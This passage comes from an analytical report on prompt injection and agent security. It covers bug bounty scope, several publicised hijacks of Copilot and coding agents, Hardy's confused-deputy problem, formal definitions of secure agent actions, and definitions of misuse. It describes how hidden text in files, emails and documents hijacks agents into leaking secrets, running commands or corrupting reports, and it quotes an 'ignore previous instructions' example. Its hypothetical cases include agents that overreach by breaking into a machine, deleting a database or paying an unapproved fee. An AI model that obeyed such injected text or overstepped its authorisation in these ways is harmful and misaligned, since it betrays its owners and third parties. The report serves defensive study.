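Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* use the term "abuse risks" for features that work as designed and still cause harm, and contrast them with security vulnerabilities, where a loophole needs a fix. For example, an app that finds a user's friends from their contacts is useful, but without a limit on look-ups a spammer could use it to build a database. The remedy is to add a quota and keep the feature. A March 2025 version of the rules covered injections that a victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets. It excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session, and harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible.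 In October 2025 Google opened a dedicated programme for AI products, which put "rogue actions" in scope and kept content problems out.

The table shows how the published rules would probably apply to the four cases, leaving out case A, where there is nothing to report. The last column uses Google's rules from March 2025.

| Case | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: attack on a competitor | Out, because no other user of the product is affected | Out if it took a jailbreak, otherwise unclear | Out, because ordinary tools can do the same |
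| C: scan set off by a supplier's document | In, as a privileged action on the owner's behalf | In, if it does harm and works at least half the time | In, if the owner can't see it and it changes the owner's assets |
| D: break-in to finish a job | Not listed | In, if the harm is plausible and material | Not listed |

The companies agree most about case C. Case D has no attacker, so it shows the limits of rules that assume one. Microsoft and Google both allow themselves to accept problems they haven't listed, so they might still accept a good report about case D.

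### Disputed reports

In January 2026 the engineer John Russell publicly disputed Microsoft's handling of four reports about Copilot. According to HackingPassion, a security site, Russell had made the assistant leak its system prompt, got files past its upload restrictions, and run commands in its sandbox. Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". The security company TecnetOne says the debate that followed was about whether such behaviour is a threat or a known limitation of language models.

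Microsoft's decision fits its published rules. System-prompt leaks are out of scope, and a sandbox is meant for running commands safely, so running one there crosses no boundary unless its effects get out. None of the three results involves another person's data. Russell's best reply was that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same methods. That counts against the idea that all language models have to behave this way, and it shows that Copilot could be more careful, but not that it broke a security rule.

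Microsoft did patch Copilot that month against another attack, which the security company Varonis had named Reprompt. TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that a single link could hijack someone's Copilot session and extract their data, so Reprompt had a victim other than the attacker.

A dispute over GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, is harder to judge. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, reports that a file name in a software project could act as an instruction to the assistant. In Tenable's test, the assistant then ran a program from the project that sent the contents of a file on the user's computer to an outside server. The attack didn't succeed every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. Tenable first contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025 and submitted the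 finding to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on 6 August. On 3 October Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, because it matched the intended design of "Workspace Trust", a code editor feature that lets users declare that they trust a project's files. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October and published its finding, noting that no fix would follow.

Microsoft's position has some merit. Someone who trusts a project has accepted that its code may run, and programmers often run unfamiliar setup programs. Under the CVE rules, too, an authorised user's choice should not count as a vulnerability, provided it is well understood. But a programmer may trust a project enough to run its code when asked and still be surprised that the assistant can follow instructions in a file name. Tenable also points out that people may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding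 them. If so, their approvals are weaker evidence of what they accepted than Microsoft's argument requires.

In a third dispute, the vendors paid for the reports but did not publicise the flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three agents that work on GitHub projects: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Text that the agents read while working made them reveal secrets such as access keys. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 in November. GitHub first called the finding a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None issued a CVE number or a public advisory, though Anthropic updated the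 security advice in its documentation.

Guan objects that people running older versions may never learn of the danger, since security scanners look for CVE numbers. The Next Web partly attributes the silence to incomplete defences and the lack of an established procedure for disclosing such flaws. But the current CVE rules recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix exists, particularly when people other than the supplier need to act, as users did here by updating. A supplier that scores a flaw at 9.4 will also find it hard to argue that the flaw is not a vulnerability.

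Some hijacks do receive CVE numbers. In December 2025 Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, a victim who clicked one link could expose whatever they had shared with Copilot in that session, and emails and files from any connected accounts. The attack could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they remained even after the victim changed their password. Microsoft catalogued the chain as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and fixed it in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no sign that criminals had used it.

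Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers, so users had nothing to install, yet the flaw got a public vulnerability number. The flaws in the coding agents got none, even though their users needed to update. Vendors don't yet seem to assign these numbers consistently.

### Is prompt injection itself the vulnerability?

Joseph Thacker, who hunts for bugs in AI products, thinks many such disputes start with people misnaming the flaw. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, he argues that prompt injection is usually just the delivery method for an attack. He roughly estimates that 95% of the time, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection.

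His example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker sends an email containing instructions, and the assistant's summary, with a login code in it, ends up with the attacker. Thacker describes three ways the summary could get out, each with its own fix:

- The application automatically loads an image from the attacker's website, and the request for the image carries the data. The application should ask the user first, or load images only from trusted sites.
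- The assistant emails the summary to the attacker. The application should make the user approve outgoing messages.
- The assistant visits a web address that contains the data. The application should block such visits, require approval, or allow only addresses that the user supplied.

None of these fixes requires the model to recognise an injection. Thacker also recommends instructing the model to ignore commands in emails, but expects attackers to get round that. He wants researchers to name the specific flaw, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". Companies have rejected reports as duplicates because each mentioned prompt injection, even though the flaws needed different repairs. His advice is consistent with the CVE rules, which recommend separate numbers for flaws that a supplier can fix independently.

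Several of the Copilot attacks fit his account. An article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site describes SearchLeak, which Microsoft rated critical and catalogued as CVE-2026-42824. The attack combined an injection with two more conventional web flaws, one in how Copilot displayed its answers and the other in a Bing image service. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, about another Copilot flaw with a CVE number, uses Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" to explain such leaks. An assistant is at risk when it has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The 365 Copilots have the first two by default, so the outward channel is the natural place for a fix.

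mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, from April 2025, goes further and recommends treating injections like malware. Nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, because a general-purpose computer will run harmful programs as well as useful ones. On this view, researchers should share successful injections openly and save private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture. Blocking one prompt and calling the problem "fixed" only misleads users, since another prompt will soon work. The CVE rules already treat malware this way, as general-purpose malicious code can't count as a vulnerability.

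Others also apply the word "vulnerability" to weaknesses that nobody can fully repair. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of AI vulnerability, many of them only partly patchable. They would manage some of these as "structural risks", with restrictions and monitoring, and they want clear criteria for cataloguing them. Thacker's advice is similar in practice, because it also puts safeguards around the model. They and Thacker disagree mainly about whether the model's own weakness belongs in the record. There is a good reason to include it, because a company choosing an agent needs to know that the weakness will remain after the vendor has closed every known leak.

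Thacker makes an exception for cases where no safeguard around the model would help, accepting that injection is itself the vulnerability in these cases and putting them at about 5%. Suppose an AI system reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker plants text in the logs that makes it ignore a real attack. The harm comes from the system's mistaken judgement, and the only sure safeguard would be for a person to review everything, which would defeat the purpose of the system.

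That share may well be larger for general agents, because people rely on them for judgements and finished documents. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports an attack that data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed in July 2026. Hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot halve the figures in a financial report and copy the same hidden instructions into the finished file, which could then affect the next one. Microsoft had made two fixes since Måløy's report in March, but neither closed the underlying flaw. The attack doesn't need to send any data out, because the damage is in the document Copilot was asked to write. Microsoft's 2024 table might class this as manipulated output, and therefore a content issue. But the CVE definition covers harm to integrity, which surely includes halving the figures in a financial report.

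Thacker's fixes are also harder to apply to agents with broader jobs. An email assistant can work without loading images from strangers' websites, but the company's agent needs its shell for the audit. Asking the owner to approve every command would work only if the owner kept reading the requests. To block only the commands that come from a supplier's document, the system has to track whose instructions it is carrying out.

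## Vulnerability as acting on the wrong authority

Programs carried out requests on the wrong person's authority long before AI agents existed. A program that does this is called a confused deputy, and the standard example is a compiler that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Many security researchers see prompt injection as a new form of this problem. This suggests another definition of an exploit, as something that makes a system act on authority that the person behind the request doesn't have.

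### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

Hardy's "nearly true story" took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a statistics file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, including Tymshare's billing records.

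One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Nothing in the program malfunctioned. The compiler put the debugging output where the user asked, and the operating system let a licensed program write in its home directory. In Hardy's view, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence, although nobody had changed the part that wrote the output.

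He also shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could have refused to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could have refused to write debugging output in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a command that let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

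Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters" and can't separate the authority it gets from each. He solved this by replacing the licence, a form of ambient authority, with capability tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to use it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions:

1. A user lacks some privilege.
2. The deputy, meaning the program that acts for the user, has it.
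3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence, the deputy uses the privilege.

The billing file meets all four conditions, but so does the statistics file. Customers presumably had no right to write to the statistics file, yet whenever a customer ran the compiler, it wrote to that file, as Tymshare intended. The conditions leave out what the privilege was for. Tymshare had given the compiler its licence to record statistics, and the user got the compiler to use that licence for something else.

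### Agents as confused deputies

An agent may hold a company's credentials, act for an employee and read a stranger's email, all within one context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't mention that the user only wanted the invoices read. The second agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can check the credential, but it can't detect that the order started with a stranger's email.

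This is harder than Hardy's case because the agent's decision depends on wording and partly on chance, authority passes along a chain of people, agents and services, and the attacker's request arrives as text inside a document. Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from the code it was compiling. David C of the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" because they lack this separation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes his advice that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

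Researchers apply Hardy's term to two different situations. In one, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, which the agent can look up but the employee isn't allowed to see. The agent should then act with only the employee's permissions. In the other, which includes case C, an outsider makes the request through something the agent reads. Limiting the agent to its owner's permissions would not help there, because the owner is allowed to scan the company's machines. The agent needs to detect that the request didn't come from the owner.

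### Judging an action by its context

Siu, He, Song and colleagues have developed this idea in detail in two papers, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* from March 2026 and a position paper that Siu and colleagues published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July. They argue that an action is secure or insecure only in relation to its context. The March paper defines the context at each step as a tuple, which is an ordered list, of six items:

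C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

The running example is a cooking assistant whose user has asked it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients.

- p is the user's prompt.
- Tr, the trajectory, records each action so far and what came back, such as a list of recipes.
- M is the agent's memory, which includes the developer's standing instructions and perhaps the user's dietary restrictions.
- E is the state of outside systems, such as the contents of the shopping cart.
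- S is the set of sources that the system has currently authenticated. The user is in this set, and recipe blogs are not.
- G is a graph of permissions, which shows which sources may access or influence which others.

If two agents take the same action in contexts that differ only in S, one action could be legitimate and the other a violation. To be secure, an action must have all four properties in this table.

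| Property | What it requires | How the cooking assistant could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Source authorisation | Instructions come from a source entitled to give them | It pays with a particular card because the recipe website told it to |
| Task alignment | The overall objective is one the agent may pursue, and the agent keeps to it | It starts shopping for pans |
| Action alignment | Each action serves the objective | It records the user's conversation in case somebody mentions an ingredient |
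| Data isolation | Information goes only where the permissions allow | It tells one user about another's grocery budget |

Checking these properties takes information that an ordinary log doesn't contain. The March paper represents this information with five "oracles", imaginary functions that always give the right answer. One identifies which texts acted as instructions for an action, and another where each text came from. A third extracts the objective from the user's prompt, and the last two check whether the trajectory and the next action serve it. Cryptographers use ideal functions in a similar way, to state what a protocol should achieve before asking how closely a real protocol can match it.

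The paper then combines the properties into a formal test. An action is secure if and only if:

1. the objective is allowed and the trajectory serves it;
2. the action serves the objective;
3. every source of an instruction behind the action is authenticated, or the action serves the objective;
4. the permissions allow every flow of information that the action causes.

The second half of condition 3 lets the assistant follow a recipe. "Bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthenticated website, but following it serves the objective of making dinner. However, the second half also makes condition 3 redundant. Condition 2 already requires the action to serve the objective, so condition 3 can fail only when condition 2 also fails. For example, the paper treats the website's choice of payment card as a violation of source authorisation, but paying for the ingredients serves the objective, so the payment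 would count as secure under the paper's own formula.

The July paper drops the exception and requires source authorisation in every case. The recipe then needs authority too, which the user presumably grants by asking the assistant to follow it. But that authority covers the cooking, not the choice of card. A workable version of the property would therefore have to record which sources may give instructions and which decisions those instructions may cover.

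Source authorisation can also fail without causing harm. If an agent ends its summary with a rhyme because of an instruction on a web page, it has obeyed someone with no authority over it. By Microsoft's standard, this would not be a vulnerability because it has no security impact.

### The 45 injected tasks

Siu and colleagues found innocent readings for 45 injected tasks, 27 from AgentDojo and 18 from WASP, two benchmarks that test whether agents obey injected instructions. For each task, one author looked for a routine situation in which a real user would want it done.

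For example, one injection tells an agent to delete a file from a cloud drive, which users often ask for when they clear out old files. Another tells a banking agent to transfer $30,000 in instalments of less than $10,000 each. A customer with a daily transfer limit could request the same transfers to move a down payment.

If the same action can be a routine request in one situation and an attack in another, no rule based only on the action can classify both correctly. This holds even if some of the innocent situations are unusual, because one possible counterexample per action is enough. A single author with a thesis to defend examined the 45 pairs, but this matters little because readers can judge the pairs for themselves.

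The count doesn't measure how common the innocent situations are. Users delete files all the time, but few split $30,000 into small transfers, which is also a warning sign of money laundering. If honest customers made that request only twice as often as attackers, a third of such requests would be attacks, and a bank would be right to check them all. So the content of a request can be good evidence of an attack, even though content alone doesn't make a request an attack.

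The wording around a request is evidence as well. In AgentDojo's own tests, a detector for injected text cut successful attacks by 86%, according to the March paper. But the agent also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, 41.5% instead of 69.0%. Attackers can also change their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against injections that a language model kept rewriting based on what had worked. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed injection aimed at an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28% of attacks succeeded when the injections were rewritten.

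Siu and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how well content filters can perform, and that this limit doesn't apply to checks on context. That seems right for a filter that has to decide alone, but one that only selects actions for further review could still be useful.

### The four cases

The table applies the four properties to the company's agent.

| Case | Source authorisation | Task alignment | Action alignment | Data isolation |
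|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: audit of the company's machines | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| B: attack on a competitor | Holds | Fails only if a rule forbids the goal | Holds | Fails only if the permissions exclude the competitor's machines |
| C: scan set off by a supplier's document | Fails | Fails in the July version | Fails in the March version | Holds unless the results leave the company |
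| D: break-in to finish a job | Holds | Holds if the agent is still doing that job | Fails if the job did not authorise a break-in | Depends on the permissions for the locked machine |

Both papers fault the source in case C, because the supplier had no authority to order a scan, but they judge the action differently. The March paper compares the action with the owner's original job, which a password scan does not advance, so the scan fails on action. The July paper compares it with whatever objective the agent is now pursuing, so the scan passes on action and the new objective fails on task. The verdict is the same, but counting failures by property would give different totals for the two versions.

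In case D no outsider gave the agent an instruction, so the fault has to be somewhere else. The July paper has a similar example, in which an agent told to fix a full disk deletes the production database. This is a failure of action alignment if the agent is still trying to free up space, but a failure of task alignment if it has given up on the disk and is now trying to destroy data. By that standard, the break-in in case D is a failure of action alignment, because the agent is still trying to get the file for its original job.

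However, the March paper's oracle checks whether an action "contributes to" the objective, and the break-in does contribute, because it gets the file. Deleting the database also contributes, because it frees up space. These actions are wrong because the owner's request didn't authorise such means, and both papers use the word "authorize" when explaining their examples. Applying the oracle therefore requires knowing what limits the owner would have set if asked, so it depends on an implicit security policy, as the CVE rules do.

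Case B passes the source test because the owner is the agent's principal, and the action test because guessing passwords serves the owner's goal. It fails the task test only if that goal is outside the set of allowed objectives. The March paper takes this set from the model's safety training. Read literally, that would be circular, because a model's agreement to the attack would be evidence that the attack was allowed. Elsewhere the paper avoids this by treating the set as an ideal that training only approximates, but then someone has to specify what the ideal contains.

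The theory's example of a forbidden goal is making a biological weapon, which it excludes in every context. Breaking into machines to test their passwords, however, can be a crime or a paid service depending on whether their owner has agreed, so the set of allowed objectives would have to include that condition. The permission graph could also exclude the competitor's machines, but the agent owner's company would normally draw up the graph. Either way, the rule that protects the competitor comes from outside the theory, which can only be used to check whether the agent broke it.

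### Can anyone build the oracles?

Nobody can build the oracles exactly, as the March paper acknowledges. Working out which text caused an action is an unsolved problem, and current methods of looking inside a model give only rough answers. A developer could train the model to name the instructions it is following, but its answer might be a rationalisation. The definition also treats each text as either an instruction or not, although texts influence a model to different degrees.

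The model can't reliably identify its own sources, either. Agent software labels each passage with a role, such as "user" or "tool". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent these roles internally and found that models identify the speaker by how the text sounds, regardless of its label. If a command on a web page sounds like something the user would write, the model treats it as the user's. Attacks were more likely to succeed when this confusion was stronger.

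The software around the model can do better, because it fetched the web page and can record where the text came from. It can also mark that text for the model. Microsoft's "Spotlighting" has several ways of doing this, one of which puts a special character between the words of outside text and tells the model not to obey text marked that way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Spotlighting on GPT-4o, another older model, and the share of successful attacks fell from 38% to 28%. The agent still did its ordinary work about as well, but Spotlighting is far from an oracle.

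Siu and colleagues reply that systems can use approximations. An operator who worries most about injections can focus on tracking sources and check the other properties loosely. The operator can also have the system flag suspicious actions without blocking them. This defends the definition fairly well, since a definition can be correct even when it is hard to apply, but it is less reassuring to a company that has to decide in real time whether to let its agent run a command.

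Investigating afterwards is easier. If the company suspects that the supplier's document caused the scan in case C, it can run the agent several times with the document and several times without it, in a copy of the system. If the scan appears in most runs with the document and in none without it, the document very probably caused it. Anthropic used a similar method when it re-ran its models with altered evidence. These tests could settle many disputes over bug reports, although they can't stop an attack.

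### When does an action serve the task?

The idea of "serving the task" is vague, and some user requests make it vaguer. Ma and colleagues divide requests into three groups:

- In a fully specified request, the user names the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- In a "param-open" request, the user names the action and leaves some details to a document, as in "Pay the bill" followed by a file name.
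- In an "action-open" request, the user leaves the action itself to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

Hijacking worked best in the last group, the action-open cases. Without any defence, fixed injections against GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. When the user has asked the agent to do whatever a list contains, an injected item can pass as one more task, so it doesn't need to look like an instruction from the user. A check on whether the item serves the user's objective has almost nothing to compare it with. Because action alignment can't identify the injected item, the defence has to rely on source authorisation, which here means checking who could write on the list.

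Narrower requests can be unclear too. Li and colleagues point out that most third-party instructions are harmless and many are necessary, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The same sentence may deserve trust on a website's official form but not in a customer review. All 60 tasks in their benchmark include at least one helpful third-party instruction. PIGuard could not tell these from attacks, and using it cut GPT-4o's task completion rate from 53% to 10% even when nobody was attacking. *AlignSentinel* (2026) presents a detector that tries to make this distinction by sorting text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that agree with it, and text that isn't an instruction.

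Siu and colleagues accept that someone has to infer what the agent is trying to do, and regard this as a tractable research problem. They give some clear examples. An agent fixing a login bug may update a related security library, but it has drifted if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries. The cases in between are harder, because two reasonable owners might disagree about whether the agent had gone too far. The theory probably can't be used to settle those cases until the owner has stated a preference.

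### Is least privilege enough?

A more conservative engineer might say that none of this is needed, because an injected instruction can't do much if the agent holds only the rights its current job requires.

Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't remove the confusion. In Hardy's example, Tymshare could have protected the billing records by letting the compiler write only to the statistics file. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten it. Hardy warns anyone looking for a different solution that the statistics file needs protection too.

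Siu and colleagues make a similar point about agents. In cases A and C, the agent uses the same rights for the same commands, so permissions could allow the audit and prevent the hijacked scan only if they changed with each job. Some systems do change them. Progent, for example, updates the agent's access to tools as it works. Ma and colleagues found that Progent and two other systems that restrict an agent's actions kept attacks to 11% or less in all three groups of requests. In those tests, Progent lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points.

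That small loss of utility depended on the tasks. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan. All of AgentDyn's tasks do, and they involve more tools. On those tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 7%, because it had trouble assigning the right permissions and eventually blocked almost every useful tool. So least privilege may well be enough in practice for predictable jobs. But many of a general agent's jobs aren't predictable, and whoever sets permissions for those needs to know what serves the task, which least privilege was supposed to make unnecessary.

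### Hijacking as social engineering

In social engineering, an attacker deceives a person who has access instead of breaking the technology. OpenAI compares a hijacked agent to a deceived customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but reads messages from strangers, some of whom lie. Employers expect a few lies to succeed, so they limit the size of refunds and have software flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the limits that a human in the same job would have.

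It applies this by looking for two things an attacker needs, a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Like Thacker's fixes, this does not require anyone to recognise the lie.

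OpenAI had earlier made a similar comparison between prompt injection and social engineering when it discussed attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. In one attack, a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison misleading because social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and training can make people more careful, while prompt injection exploits the design of language models, which only their developers can change. It argued that OpenAI was shifting responsibility onto users, or at least suggesting that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

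OpenAI advised Atlas users to give explicit instructions and avoid broad ones, such as asking the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. AutoDojo's results suggest this is sound advice, but users who follow it give up some of the delegation that makes an agent worth having.

Agents also fall for tricks that people don't. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, which no worker would do. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Schneier and Raghavan attribute some of the difference to training, since developers chose to make models so confident and eager to please, but they think real resistance will take fundamental advances in AI science.

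OpenAI's comparison is therefore more useful as design advice than as an account of who is at fault. A company can be blamed for giving a gullible clerk too much access, but an agent's gullibility, unlike the clerk's, is partly the result of its vendor's choices. The comparison also doesn't help with case B, where the owner who orders the attack on a competitor hasn't deceived the agent about who is asking.

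## What counts as misuse

Misuse, as in case B, is harmful use of an agent by someone entitled to give it instructions. That entitlement distinguishes misuse from hijacking. It is harder to decide which uses count as harmful.

### One payment, four causes

Suppose a company's agent can make bank transfers, and £10,000 goes to an account that should never have received it. This could have happened in four ways:

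- Misuse: the finance director told the agent to pay the money into the director's own account.
- Hijacking: hidden text in an invoice told the agent to make the payment.
- Malfunction: the agent was paying a real supplier and swapped two digits of the account number.
- Overreach: the director asked the agent to get a delayed shipment released, and it paid a middleman a fee that nobody had approved.

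The director was entitled to instruct the agent but not to take the money, so the right to give instructions does not make every instruction legitimate. Malfunction and overreach are easy to confuse because neither involves a culprit. A more competent agent would not have malfunctioned by swapping the digits, but it might have overreached sooner by finding the middleman.

Researchers use the word "misuse" less consistently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 tests of agent safety and distinguishes direct misuse, prompt injection, errors in carrying out a task and misaligned goals. It classifies a harm by its root cause, not by what the agent visibly did. But it calls the errors "tool misuse", which would cover the swapped digits. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses "misuse" for an agent's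 own choice of a dangerous tool, which this report calls overreach.

### Use against the designer's purpose

One definition of misuse is use for a purpose the designer didn't intend. Philosophers of technology have worked out in some detail what this definition could mean.

In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from actions rather than objects. For them, using a thing means carrying out a "use plan", a series of deliberate steps that includes handling the thing to reach a goal. The plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Designers devise these plans and communicate them to users through manuals, advertising or the shape of a handle. Houkes and Vermaas call a use rational if the user has good reason to expect the plan to work. Separately, they call it proper if the plan is one the relevant community accepts, usually the designer's.

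Someone who cuts a notch in wood with a screwdriver because they have no chisel is using the screwdriver improperly, but perhaps rationally. Calling this use improper is not a moral criticism, because although it may damage the screwdriver, nobody would accuse the user of anything worse than bad workmanship.

Beth Preston puts less weight on designers. In *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013), she ties a thing's proper function to its history, meaning the uses that explain why people have kept making things of that kind. Its system function is whatever it does in its present setting. Driving screws is a screwdriver's proper function because it explains why factories still make screwdrivers, while cutting notches is only a system function. A new kind of device has no such history, so on this view it has no proper function yet, whatever its inventor intended. Functions can also change without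 a designer's approval, as with pipe cleaners, which shops now sell mainly for children's crafts.

A penetration tester's toolkit is a problem for both accounts. It contains programs for breaking into computers, and a burglar who breaks into a stranger's computer follows the same steps as a tester whose client has agreed. The designer could add "with the owner's consent" to the use plan, which would make the burglary improper. But the lack of consent, rather than the plan, would explain why, since it matters just as much if the burglar uses a tool that has no such plan. On Preston's account, burglary would be the toolkit's proper function if criminals bought most copies and those sales explained why it stayed in production.

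A general agent is sold for any purpose, and the use plan its vendor communicates is roughly "describe what you want, give the agent access, and check the result". The owner in case B follows this plan exactly. A user can still use an agent improperly in small ways, such as by skipping the check, but that is carelessness rather than misuse. Vendors do add exclusions, such as "not for attacking other people's computers". These are better understood as rules about access than as facts about what the agent is for, because a vendor can change them without changing the agent.

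Legislators have faced a similar difficulty. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk tiers largely by their intended use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as "high-risk" ones, the category that carries most of its obligations. They find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice does require extensive work to prevent misuse.

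### Use against the rules of whoever grants access

A second definition treats misuse as breaking the rules set by the agent's vendor. This is practical because the rules are written down, users can read them beforehand, and the vendor can enforce them without settling any philosophical question. The definition also sensibly excludes authorized safety testing. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, switches off a model's safeguards and sets it to attack a practice network, it isn't misusing the model, because the vendor has agreed to let it do what ordinary customers may not.

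However, rules forbid many harmless things. An employee whose company allows an agent only for work might have it plan a child's birthday party. This breaks the rule and perhaps costs the company a few pence. If that is misuse, the word covers both the party and the attack on a competitor, and readers learn very little from a report that an agent was "misused" 500 times last month.

Rules can also permit harm, or there may be no rules. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that sophisticated users can run open models, whose weights are public, on their own machines without constraints. In case B, an owner with such a model could be the only person setting the agent's rules, and would hardly forbid the attack. It would be odd to call the attack misuse if the model is rented but not if it is downloaded.

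It can also be unclear whose rules count. A single job may fall under the model vendor's terms, the employer's policy and the conditions of every website the agent visits, and these can conflict. Users often don't know the limits, either. Rescorla describes people who ask a chatbot for something without knowing that its designers had ruled it out. Models also sometimes refuse innocent requests, so honest users learn to rephrase and try again. Retrying after a refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

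### Use that wrongs someone else

The owner's offence in case B is against the competitor, which had not agreed to let anyone guess its passwords. This suggests defining misuse as use that wrongs a third party.

Wronging people is different from making them worse off. If an agent finds its owner cheaper suppliers and a competitor loses customers as a result, the competitor is worse off but hasn't been wronged. A landlord whose agent reads a tenant's email has wronged the tenant, even if the tenant is no worse off. Consent matters too, since a tester whose client has agreed to the test wrongs nobody.

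The phrase "third party" is too narrow. The finance director who takes the £10,000 wrongs the company, which is one of the agent's principals and so not a third party. "Someone other than the person giving the instruction" covers both third parties and the company. The table compares the three definitions.

| Use | Against the designer's purpose | Against the rules of access | Wrongs someone else |
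|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a notch in one's own wood with a screwdriver | Yes | No rules apply | No |
| Running a tester's toolkit on a consenting client's machines | No | No | No |
| Running the same toolkit on a stranger's machines | Only if the purpose includes consent | Only if the licence requires consent | Yes |
| Planning a party with an agent reserved for work | No | Yes | Barely |
| Case A: audit of the company's machines | No | No, if the vendor allows audits | No |
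| Case B: attack on a competitor | Unclear | Yes with most vendors, no with an unrestricted model | Yes |

The definition in the last column comes closest to what people mean by misuse, but it has problems. It leaves out people who use an agent to hurt themselves, which most vendors want to prevent. It is also vague when an act wrongs many people slightly, as with disinformation. People who disagree about what wrongs whom will also disagree about what counts as misuse. And the agent often can't see the deciding fact, such as whether a machine's owner has agreed. That makes misuse harder to stop, but it doesn't make the definition wrong.

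A workable definition of misuse is that someone entitled to instruct an agent uses it to wrong another person. A vendor can prohibit other uses too, and call them breaches of its terms. Case C falls outside the definition because the supplier was not entitled to instruct the agent, and case D because nobody used the agent to break in. The definition leaves open how much the user must have known or intended, which matters most when permission depends on intent.

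### How American courts treated general-purpose tools

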